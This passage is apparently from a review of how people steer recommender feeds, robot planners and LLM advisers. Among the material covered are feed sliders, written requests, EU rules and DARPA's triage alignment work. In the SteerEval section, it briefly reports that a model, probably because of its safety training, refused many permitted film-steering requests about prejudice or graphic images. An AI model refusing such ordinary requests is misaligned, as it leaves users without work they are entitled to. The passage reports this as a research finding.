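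Physicians' preferences may also be too unstable for any control to match closely. Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, had oncologists and physicists in one department judge plans and request improvements. When one oncologist assessed plans a second time, the requests agreed with the first set only 28% of the time. For a physicist, agreement was 46%. Physicians differ from each other too. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer* (2025), four physicians compared the same 15 pairs of plans. Two preferred the manual plan in five pairs each, and another preferred it in one.

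A fixed protocol avoids some of this variation, but only by settling on one group's preferences. A fair test of alignment would have physicians choose blind between two equally well optimized plans, one they had navigated to themselves and one from the hospital's protocol. They would repeat each choice so that researchers could tell a real preference from a passing one.

### Matching a robot's path to an intention

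Researchers can avoid unstable preferences by telling people what to want. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, gave 24 participants written commands for a robot, such as to take a quick and safe path across a map. The program had already computed a set of Pareto-optimal paths that traded off speed, safety and staying hidden from enemies. Participants chose among them with three different controls:

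- Palette: they mixed three colors, one for each criterion, as a painter would.
- Sliders: they moved three sliders that always added up to 100, so raising one lowered the others.
- Prism: they pointed at a spot in a colored triangle.

With a fourth control, they ignored the computed paths and drew their own by placing waypoints on the map.

Drawing a path was the slowest and least accurate method. The other three were about equally accurate, at 90% or more, but the prism took more time and effort than the palette or sliders. Participants found the palette easiest to use.

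The accuracy scores are less impressive than they sound. They use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of numbers and ignores their size. If the command calls for speed and safety equally, someone who leaves the palette on its default of equal thirds scores 82%.

Cosine similarity has a further flaw when conditions change during a mission. Suppose the operator wants 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for stealth, and the robot's path matches this exactly. Then the enemies move away, and the path's stealth score rises to 0.7. The path is now better, but the ratio between its scores has changed, so its similarity to the operator's intention falls from 1 to 0.85. A robot that relied on this measure might therefore abandon a path that had improved.

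Shaikh and Goodrich, in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), propose the intent threshold margin instead. It measures how far the operator would have to lower their demands before a path met all of them. If the operator wants a score of Iₖ on criterion k and the path scores pₖ, the path qualifies when

pₖ ≥ Iₖ − εₖ for every criterion k

The program starts with every εₖ at zero and raises them in steps, which were 15% of the corresponding Iₖ in the experiment. Suppose the operator wants 0.4 for stealth and 0.7 for speed, and a path scores 0.3 and 0.8. The first step lowers the stealth demand to 0.34 and the second lowers it to 0.28, at which point the path qualifies. As in the Chebyshev rule, the margin a path needs depends on its worst shortfall, but here a path gains nothing by exceeding a demand. In the mission above, the path qualifies at step zero both before and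 after the enemies leave.

To test the measure, Shaikh and Goodrich asked people online to rank four paths on each of nine maps by how well each path fitted a written command. Across 47 participants, the average rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the margin's rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual rankings agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.71.

The margin and cosine similarity gave the same ranking on eight of the nine maps, so the experiment does not show that the margin is better. The maps never changed, so the flaw that motivated the new measure could not appear. The researchers also translated each command into numbers themselves, so the experiment did not test the step that physicians seem to find hardest, which is working out what they want and expressing it through the controls.

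## Sliders and written requests that re-rank feeds

A social media feed picks a few dozen posts out of millions, many times a day. Most feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of criteria, which are predictions of how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each post. The platform is usually the operator because it sets the weights. Sliders and written requests give users part of that role by letting them re-rank their own feeds.

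### Where an edit acts

MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, shows all its ranking steps in a settings panel. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe the panel as of September 2026, when the feed had more than 60,000 daily users. It has three stages, as most recommender systems do:

1. Sources: the feed collects candidate posts. In the example panel, 30% of the weight goes to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% to popular posts. The time window is seven days.
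2. Ranking: the feed scores each post on how engaging and how constructive it is. Both weights are at 0.50, and a separate politics slider is at its default of 1.0.
3. Diversification: the feed penalizes repeated authors and repeated topics.

Suppose post A scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and post B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the feed ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores, equal weights put B first, 0.60 to 0.55. Weights of 0.70 for engagement and 0.30 for constructiveness put A first, 0.69 to 0.56. But if A's author already has two posts near the top, the penalty for repeated authors could push A back below B.

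The source sliders set shares of a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. If the user raises the share for followed accounts from 30% to 60% and the others shrink in proportion, popular posts fall from 25% to about 14%.

Changing the ranking weights can only reorder the posts that the first stage collected, which is known as re-ranking. Someone who turns constructiveness all the way up will still see no constructive posts about gardening if the first stage collected none. The diversification penalties can lower a post's rank based on which other posts are in the list, which ranking weights cannot do.

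### Scoring posts on nineteen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a feed with 19 sliders, each for one value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as caring, achievement or tradition. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with similar ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

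OpenAI's GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's total is the weighted sum of its scores. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 0 on wealth gets a total of 4. A post that scores 5 on caring and 4 on wealth gets 3, so it appears lower even though it expresses more caring. Posts with equal totals keep the order the platform gave them.

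GPT-4o's scores were about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 between one person's ratings and the average of the others.

However, a post gets 0 on the scale both when it is unrelated to a value and when it contradicts that value. Raising the tolerance slider therefore cannot push an intolerant post below a neutral one.

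The first experiment tested one value at a time. A questionnaire measured the values of 141 American users of Twitter/X, and a browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts, one in the platform's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly. They identified the value-ranked list in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for the value of not upsetting other people.

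In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to five sliders or all 19. They then tried to tell their own feed from the platform's. People who had changed one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for people who had changed several.

That drop is less certain than it looks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues planned in advance to test for a steady decline as people changed more sliders, and found no significant effect (p = 0.14). The comparison between one slider and several was significant (p = 0.02), but they added it after looking at the data.

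The success rates also include lucky guesses. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment. In the second, they knew it in 45% of trials after changing one slider and in 23% after changing several.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values from the questionnaire. It is hard to say whether that is high or low. People might not want a perfect match, since someone who prizes achievement may still be tired of reading about other people's promotions. The participants had also filled in the questionnaire just before using the sliders, which may have made their settings more consistent with their answers.

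### Recognizing a feed and benefiting from it

When people recognize their feed, it shows that their settings had a visible effect in the intended direction, but it is little evidence that the feed serves them well. A feed of twenty nearly identical posts about rainforests would be easy to recognize but dull. The experiments did not measure which feed people would rather read, or how they felt after a month of reading it.

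The order of posts in the value-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with the platform's order (0.06 on average). This shows only that the feeds were different, since a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go further and conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

The posts also all came from the "For You" feed, so the platform's algorithm had already picked them as likely to hold each user's attention. The sliders reordered a pool of roughly 200 of these posts, so raising the achievement slider did nothing if the pool contained no posts about achievement.

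The filter may also have made the results look better than they would without it. Ranking every post on the platform by caring alone might fill the feed with caring posts from strangers about subjects that don't interest the person. The experiments cannot show how well the sliders would work on an unfiltered pool.

### Do people use control to narrow what they read?

One worry about adjustable feeds is that people will use them to avoid opposing views. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with political news and participants recruited in late 2021. The paper first came out in 2024, and 2026 is the date of a copy posted online.

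In the experiment, 102 Americans each voted up or down on 30 articles, which took about an hour. Half of them also had two sliders for each of 11 topics, one for how much they wanted to read about it and one for the political stance of the articles. The system ranked articles by a weighted sum:

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the person's interests and stances

Each article had a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Extremeness is the average distance of the top 200 articles' ratings from zero. Diversity is 1 when those articles are spread evenly over the five ratings and 0 when they all have the same rating. The table shows how both changed over the session, with people grouped by how extreme their recommendations were at the start.

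| | With sliders | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, low at the start | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, medium at the start | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, high at the start | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Diversity, everyone | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People with sliders who started with many extreme articles moved away from them, while those who started with few moved towards them. Diversity fell by about the same amount with and without sliders, so the sliders did not cause or prevent the narrowing. A feed can become both less extreme and less diverse if it ends up showing only centrist articles.

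The evidence is stronger for the fall in diversity than for the differences in extremeness between the two groups. Those differences have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, which are above the stricter threshold that Liu and colleagues use to account for multiple tests.

The design of the sliders may also have limited the diversity of the recommended articles. Each stance slider sets an average for its topic, so someone who wants both liberal and conservative articles about taxes has no way to ask for that. Setting the slider to the middle might produce a mix of the two or a series of centrist articles.

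People may not notice how narrow their reading is. Participants without sliders generally agreed that they had seen diverse political views, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of the political stances of the articles they had read. Such a chart might help people even without new controls.

*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) describes a movie recommender that let people choose diversity directly. For 53 days in early 2026, 22 people used the recommender, which had two modes. One ranked titles by personal taste, and the other made 60% of the list diverse in genre. People clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personal mode and 62.1% in the diverse mode. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalization and that diversity works best as an option.

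The evidence for a preference is weak. The study reports no significance test and covered only 1,867 recommendations. Even if these were independent and evenly split between the modes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. People also chose when to switch, so they may have turned to the diverse mode when they were already bored. Clicks are a poor test of diversity, since someone might choose that mode to learn what else exists and click on less of what it shows.

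### Turning a written request into a score

A panel of sliders offers only the qualities that its developer thought of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a system that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one for films with bad weather. It turns a request into one more criterion in the weighted sum:

score = predicted engagement + w × fit with the request

The hard part is estimating the fit quickly. A language model could judge every item against every request, but this would be too slow on a large platform, which may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models do the slow work in advance. One wrote requests and another scored how well films fitted them, which produced 220,000 examples. The researchers then trained a faster program on these scores. It converts each request and film into an embedding, a list of numbers,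 and estimates the fit by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

The program can compute the films' embeddings beforehand, so a new request needs only one new embedding. Because this takes little computation, the system can use the request to choose which items to collect as well as to rank them.

Predicted engagement and fit had very different spreads, the same units problem that affected the cyclist's scores. Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films on each criterion separately and mixing the ranks. In their user study, they gave the request a weight of 0.995, which would leave 0.005 for engagement, since they describe the mix as an interpolation.

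Engagement can still change the order despite its small weight, because the catalog has about 87,000 films and differences in rank can be enormous. Suppose one film ranks 10th for the request and 40,000th for engagement, and another ranks 150th and 500th. The first scores 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 40,000, or about 210, and the second scores about 152. Lower is better, so the second film is placed higher, although it fits the request less well.

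Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system for eight minutes with typed requests plus genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes with only the filters. The table shows their average ratings on a 7-point scale and what they did with the films.

| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Able to control the recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
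| Satisfied with the recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Films marked as interesting | 16% | 14% |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in films marked as interesting. The study is good evidence that typed requests make people feel more in control. It is weaker evidence that they lead to better recommendations, because participants knew which version was new, some were personal contacts of the researchers, and nobody checked whether participants later enjoyed the films.

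The system scores each film separately, so it cannot handle a request about the list as a whole, such as one for half comedies and half documentaries. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests to future work. MySky's third stage does take the whole list into account, but only by penalizing repeated authors and topics.

### How far a request moves the ranking

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured steerability, meaning how far a system's output moves in the requested direction. Each test took a written profile of a person's taste in films and added a sentence asking for more or less of a feature. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. For each request, the system ranked 100 films, half of which had the feature.

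The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen film with a given feature ranks above one without it. When a language model scored the films, asking for more of a feature raised this chance by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. These effects are small, but most requests moved the ranking in the requested direction.

A faster method, which compared embeddings of the profile and the film descriptions, moved the ranking the wrong way when people asked for less: the chance rose by 4.7 points. This is probably because a profile saying "no horror" still mentions horror, which makes it more similar to descriptions of horror films. CTRL-Rec also compares embeddings, but it trains them on judgements of how well films fit requests, including requests to filter things out, which may help it avoid this mistake.

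Content warnings were harder to steer than genres. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered their chance of ranking higher by only 0.1 points. This seems to be mainly because the model lacked information about which films these were. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the film descriptions, the average effect of asking for less of the content in a warning grew from 1.7 points to 17.2. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models probably contain far more information about films. But any model would still have trouble with a new post by an unknown author if it lacked a good description of the post.

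The model also refused or badly misread many requests, so the researchers left out 53 of the original 128 content warnings. Safety training probably caused most of the refusals, which were especially common in response to requests for more films with prejudice or graphic images.

Most people still steer feeds mainly through their behavior. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built CtrlBench-Rec to test how far that can go. Simulated users try to steer a recommender by searching and clicking, without making written requests or changing settings. Even after 200 rounds, the best group had found only about 55% of the items they were looking for.

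Rare items were especially hard to reach. After 20 rounds, the simulated users had found 7% of the film noir titles and 20% of the war films. They also found only 6% of the romances, although there were many more of those. The researchers suggest that romances vary so much that the system does not treat them as one group. If real feeds behave the same way, a person who clicks on every romance they see may still fail to steer the feed toward romances.

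The buttons on existing platforms may not work much better. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research, including Mozilla's, that found that people rarely use controls such as "See less often" and that these controls often have little effect. TikTok tells users that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. One interviewee in another study complained that marking posts "not interested" only brought more from the same category.

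Some evidence comes from a large commercial feed. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes RecBot, which lets shoppers type commands into a homepage feed on an e-commerce platform. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In a three-month comparison, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of categories people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and the value of sales rose by 1.40%.

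These effects are small, but the averages may include many people who never typed a command. Higher sales show that the company benefited, but shoppers may not have gotten what they wanted. Negative feedback is a more direct measure of whether they did, and its fall was the smallest of the three changes.

### When people cannot say what to change

A written request helps only if people know what to ask for. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese social media feeds. All 12 said their feeds became repetitive, and nine said they wanted something different but couldn't say what. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

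After a person has scrolled past about 20 items, the program RED-REC offers, without being asked, to describe the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion. It then suggests three or four options to click on, such as less food, more travel or a surprise, and asks at most one more question. New content replaces 20% to 30% of the items each time the feed refreshes.

In a lab study with 28 people, participants explored an average of 7.4 categories with RED-REC, compared with 4.1 with a chat window where they had to type a request. The typical RED-REC user typed nothing, while the typical chat user typed 73 characters.

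The study supports the idea that clicking is easier than typing when people only vaguely know what they want. The number of categories is weaker evidence of success, since the program was designed to suggest new ones. Suggestions also give some control back to the developer, who decides what kinds of options people see. Someone who would have loved posts about beekeeping may settle for travel because it was on the list.

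RED-REC and the experiment with political news both suggest that people should see what is in their feed before they try to change it.

### Should a request outlast later clicks?

Meta now offers written controls on several of its platforms. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that Facebook uses signals, such as how a person has engaged with similar content, to predict which posts that person will find valuable, and then ranks them. The company's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, says Meta wants people to be in charge of the types of content they see, though the available controls vary by region and device.

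The newest control is "Your Algorithm". Instagram introduced it for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026). It came to Facebook in October. Facebook users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). They can also mark single posts as interesting or not, and Facebook may ask them why.

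According to an Instagram post on the Civic Tech Field Guide website, ranking systems have long stored posts as embeddings, which are numbers that place similar posts close together. A language model can now give a group of similar posts a readable label, such as "men's fashion". People can then read the interests the system has inferred for them and correct them.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about it. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but also that it combines people's instructions with other signals. Trattner objects that users then cannot tell when an instruction might lose its force. For instance, they may not know what happens if they remove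 an interest and then click on a related post.

This can happen when a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum. Suppose a video about the illness has a predicted engagement of 0.6, the request to see less of the subject subtracts 0.3, and most other posts score 0.4. The video scores 0.3 and ranks below most other posts. If the person then reads one related article and the prediction rises to 0.8, the video scores 0.5 and ranks above them again, even though the person never withdrew the request.

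There are good reasons to give behavior some weight in the ranking. People put only a small part of what they want into words, so the system has to infer the rest. A request can also become outdated, as when someone asks for no wedding posts after a breakup and gets engaged two years later. And if the system misinterprets a request, later clicks may be the only sign of the mistake.

Trattner proposes different rules for different requests. A pause or removal should last as long as the user was told it would, unless the user changes it. A softer "show less" request can adapt to later behavior. People should also be able to drop one interest without losing the others, and to keep the accounts they deliberately follow.

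In the terms of the cyclist example, a removal is a hard limit and "show less" is a weight. The system must work out which one the person means. A removal can also hide too much, since someone who removes posts about an illness might miss a friend's post about having it. Trattner therefore wants platforms to show how they interpreted a request so that users can correct it.

RecBot similarly distinguishes strict rules, such as a price ceiling, from flexible preferences, such as a liking for romantic films. It also keeps people's commands separate from their clicks, so a click does not rewrite a command. When a new command contradicts an old one, the program looks for phrases such as "instead of" and replaces only the part that conflicts. This matters because many commands are about what to avoid; Tang and colleagues report that 57% of the commands on their platform were.

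Another solution is to make requests expire. On Threads, another Meta platform, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that a request lasts three days and that others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Three days suits someone who wants to follow a tournament but is much too short for someone who never wants to see posts about dieting again.

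### What European law requires

Trattner summarizes two rules about recommender settings in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways for users to influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to reach that choice directly and change it at any time. Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also let people use each of their recommender systems in at least one form that does not profile them.

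Neither article requires anything like MySky's panel. A platform can comply with Article 38 by offering one feed that uses a profile and one that does not. That choice does not help someone who wants to keep a personalized feed but see fewer disaster videos. The law also does not give people a general right to reset a feed.

A choice of feed is also less useful if it does not last. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram had been switching users back to the personalized feed when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

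The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further than the two articles. They recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with quick, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to protect minors. It is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover unfair personalization.

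Trattner wants audits to follow corrections over time. An auditor could remove a topic, keep using the feed and record whether the topic returns before the agreed date. To check a "show less" request, the auditor would need to know how often the topic would have appeared without it. SteerEval did not test whether the effect of a request lasts, and the experiments with value sliders, political news and typed film requests each lasted one session.

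## Setting the priorities of a language model that advises on decisions

When a feed turns a written request into a score, a weighted sum still decides which posts come first. A language model that gives advice can make the whole decision without multiplying scores by weights. When the cyclist moves the slider from 0.49 to 0.51, anyone who knows the scores can work out that the planner will switch to the direct road. If the cyclist instead tells a chatbot that speed should count for 51% and safety for 49%, those percentages are just more text in the model's input. They may change the recommendation, have no effect, or change something the cyclist never mentioned.

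Developers can try to make the effect of a priority more predictable by describing it carefully in the prompt, by having the model score the options and using a formula to choose among them, or by training the model to respond to weights on the decision criteria. Much of the evidence on prompts and formulas comes from a US military program on medical triage.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

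DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a program called In the Moment on decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts disagree. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), the program's test case is deciding which casualties to treat first, initially in small units in harsh surroundings and later in mass casualty events.

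Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology work on measuring what guides human medics' decisions. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build AI decision-makers that can be set to match a particular medic, and CACI tests whether people will delegate to these systems. Two other institutes cover ethics and policy. DARPA expects the results to support partly and fully automated decisions, with people able to override the algorithm.

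The program calls its criteria attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four:

- Merit focus: how far someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone prioritizes patients who are close to their own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
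- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

An operator can set each attribute high or low. For example, the operator can set affiliation focus low to tell the system to ignore which side a patient fought on.

### Describing the priority in the prompt

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios for an earlier list of six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. Each scenario's choices clearly show a high or low level of an attribute. To set a priority, they added a prompt that defines the attribute and describes how a person with a high or low level of it behaves.

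*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program of the same name for comparing such prompts, which shows two answers side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. Without a target, the model recommends treating the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. With a high target for "moral desert", it recommends treating the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

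The table shows how often a model chose the option that fitted the target. The GPT-4o figures come from *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which expanded the set to 200 scenarios.

| | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, no target | 61% | 39% |
| Falcon 7B, target in the prompt | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B, no target | 49% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B, target in the prompt | 80% | 76% |
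| GPT-4o, target in the prompt | 88% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, target plus step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 47% |

A model that ignores the target makes the same choices whether the target is high or low, so its two figures add up to 100%. GPT-4o's add up to 110%, which means that the target changed few of its choices. GPT-4o would have made most of the choices counted in the 88% anyway, but an operator who tested only high targets would not notice this.

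Hu and colleagues suspect that models lean towards the high levels by default. That may be reassuring for fairness, but it is also reasonable to ask for low risk aversion. To correct for the lean, they collect five answers with the "high" prompt and five with the "low" prompt, then count each answer to the unwanted prompt as a vote against that choice, so a choice the model makes under both prompts cancels out. This raised Llama 2's figures to 83% and 86%.

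A prompt can also make a model less accurate. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer survey questions like Americans with incomes of $100,000 or more, its accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. Their triage results were better, averaging 66% to 75% across four models, but some rest on very little data. For example, three of the models scored 83% on following protocol, which is five right answers out of six.

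Requests in ordinary language often don't specify how much weight to give each criterion. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) points out that a request for a "large and cheap" car leaves unclear how much more the buyer would pay for extra space. Models can also misapply firm requirements. In the paper's worked example, a response correctly notes that the buyer needs at least six seats but then applies a minimum of five.

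In 3,129 answers from seven models to car requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission, the recommended car clearly met the requirement 356 times and clearly broke it 34 times. None of those 34 answers came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. There was too little information to judge the rest. A formula with a hard limit would have removed every unsuitable car it had correct data on, while a limit in a prompt depends on the model applying it each time.

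### Letting a formula choose

Kitware's later method takes the final choice away from the model. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe how it works:

1. The operator sets a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute.
2. The model reads the definition of one attribute and five similar scenarios with known scores, then scores every option on that attribute. It does the same for each of the others.
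3. A formula picks the option whose scores s are closest to the targets t:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (sₙ − tₙ)²]

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, gives an example in which a medic must choose between treating a soldier from their own unit and a wounded enemy. The target for ingroup bias (the paper's term for affiliation focus) is 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so the program selects the soldier, whose score is closer to the target. With these scores, the decision changes when the target drops below 50. The operator can work out this threshold in advance, which isn't possible with a prompt.

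The program can also store the scores and reuse them, so an operator could try all 117,649 combinations of targets (six attributes with seven levels each) without running the model again.

In tests on pairs of chatbot answers rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the formula picked the right answer 68% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 57% when the prompt described the targets. On moral questions the figures were 59% and 55%. The formula did better than guessing, which would give about 50%, but it was still often wrong. With a smaller model and all five qualities in one prompt, prompting did no better than guessing. The formula handled high and low targets about equally well.

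The remaining errors come from the model's scores, and changing the targets cannot correct them. A target sets how much of an attribute an option should show, not how important that attribute is. An option that shows more fairness than the target therefore counts as a worse match than one that meets it exactly. All attributes count equally, so an operator cannot make fairness matter twice as much as loyalty. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work.

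DecisionFlow uses a weighted sum, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but the language model chooses the criteria and the weights after reading the operator's goal. With GPT-4o, this method raised accuracy to 68% on low targets and kept it at about 90% on high ones.

The triage poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues grades a decision-maker by an alignment score, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1:

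alignment score = 1 − |average attribute value of its choices − target|

If the target is 0.7 and the chosen options average 0.6, the score is 0.9. The formula method improved on an ordinary model's score by 31% on average.

Because the score uses an average, it can reward inconsistency. Suppose every scenario offers one choice worth 1.0 and one worth 0.1, and the target is 0.6. The formula always picks the first choice, which is closer to the target, and gets an alignment score of 0.6. A program that picked the first choice in a random five of every nine scenarios would average exactly 0.6 and get a perfect score. A medic with a moderate affiliation focus presumably has reasons for favoring the unit in some cases and not in others, and we can't tell from the average whether the program picked the same cases.

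McVay and colleagues report that the tuned AI matched its targets significantly better than the untuned baseline on all four single attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The results held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Training a model to respond to weights

A developer can also train the model so that a number in the prompt has a consistent effect. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call their version MAESTRO. At each training step, the program draws a set of weights and writes them at the start of a prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The model answers, and separate programs score the answer for harmlessness and helpfulness. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, using the weights in the prompt:

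reward = 0.8 × harmlessness score + 0.2 × helpfulness score

Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely. After many rounds with different weights, one model can produce a range of trade-offs.

The results depend on which priority weights the model is trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it made the range of trade-offs collapse, and training on lopsided weights restored that range. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights that currently earn the model the lowest reward. It produced the best trade-offs on most tasks after about nine hours on one graphics processor, a tenth of the computing time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

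A reward can be low even when the model cannot improve. A perfect route planner gets a total of 0.9 at either end of the cyclist's slider but only 0.55 in the middle, because no route is both fast and safe. MAESTRO could waste extra training on such weights.

Trained models also differ in what a weight means. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Training on a weighted sum produced fishermen who spent almost all their time on one activity, even with intermediate weights. This is often the best way to maximize a weighted sum, because if an hour of gathering wood earns more points than an hour of fishing, the best plan is to gather wood all day.

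He et al. add a penalty when the scores differ too much from the weights, so "70% wood, 30% fish" pulls the two scores towards 0.7 and 0.3. This is probably closer to what most people mean by the request. However, it makes each weight a target, and the penalty applies even when the model exceeds it.

Without such training, numbers in a prompt work less well. *MATO* (2026) compares methods by lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and raising the weight on humor to match. Three methods that involve training gave a smooth, well-spread set of trade-offs. An ordinary model with the weights in its prompt gave good answers, but its trade-offs were poorly spread, so some steps changed the balance between helpfulness and humor much more than others.

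The main limitation of the trained models is that they respond only to qualities chosen before training. An operator who wants to add another, such as brevity, has to go back to the developer. Users also seldom state explicit weights and expect the model to adapt as they go, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

### When one priority moves others

Unlike a route planner, which picks from existing roads, a language model writes its own answer, and asking it to change one quality can unnecessarily change others. For example, a text can be both formal and easy to read, but a model that has mostly seen formal writing in difficult texts may make its answer harder to read when asked to be more formal.

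*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures steerability by having models rewrite texts. It distinguishes the error of changing the requested quality by the wrong amount from the error of changing other qualities. Suppose someone asks for a text to be made 3 points more formal, and the new version is 3 points more formal but also 4 points harder to read. The total change is 5 points (the square root of 3² + 4²). The side effect is the unrequested change divided by the total, which is 4/5, or 0.8, where 1 is the worst possible.

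Side effects were severe in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, although better models in some families got closer to the requested amount. More detailed instructions, a 1-to-10 scale and warnings about what not to do helped only slightly.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomized the price, guest rating, chain membership and other features to measure how much each one changed the recommendation. They then converted each effect into dollars per night by comparing it with the effect of a higher price.

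The models' recommendations treated an eco-certificate as worth $65 a night when the traveler was an environmentally conscious couple, compared with $37 for a family on a budget. They also marked down chain hotels by about $17 for the couple and $5 for the family, with no clear markdown for a business traveler. Some environmentally minded people do avoid chains, so the larger markdown for the couple may be sensible. Still, an operator who wanted only greener hotels would also get fewer chains, and might not realize it.

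### Checking an edit by reading the explanation

The easiest way to check an edit is to ask the model for its main reason. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how reliable such answers are. They gave eight versions of four language models repeated choices between two options, such as drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four criteria. The model chose one option and named the criterion that mattered most.

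Freedman and Toni then estimated from the model's earlier choices how much each criterion really counted:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

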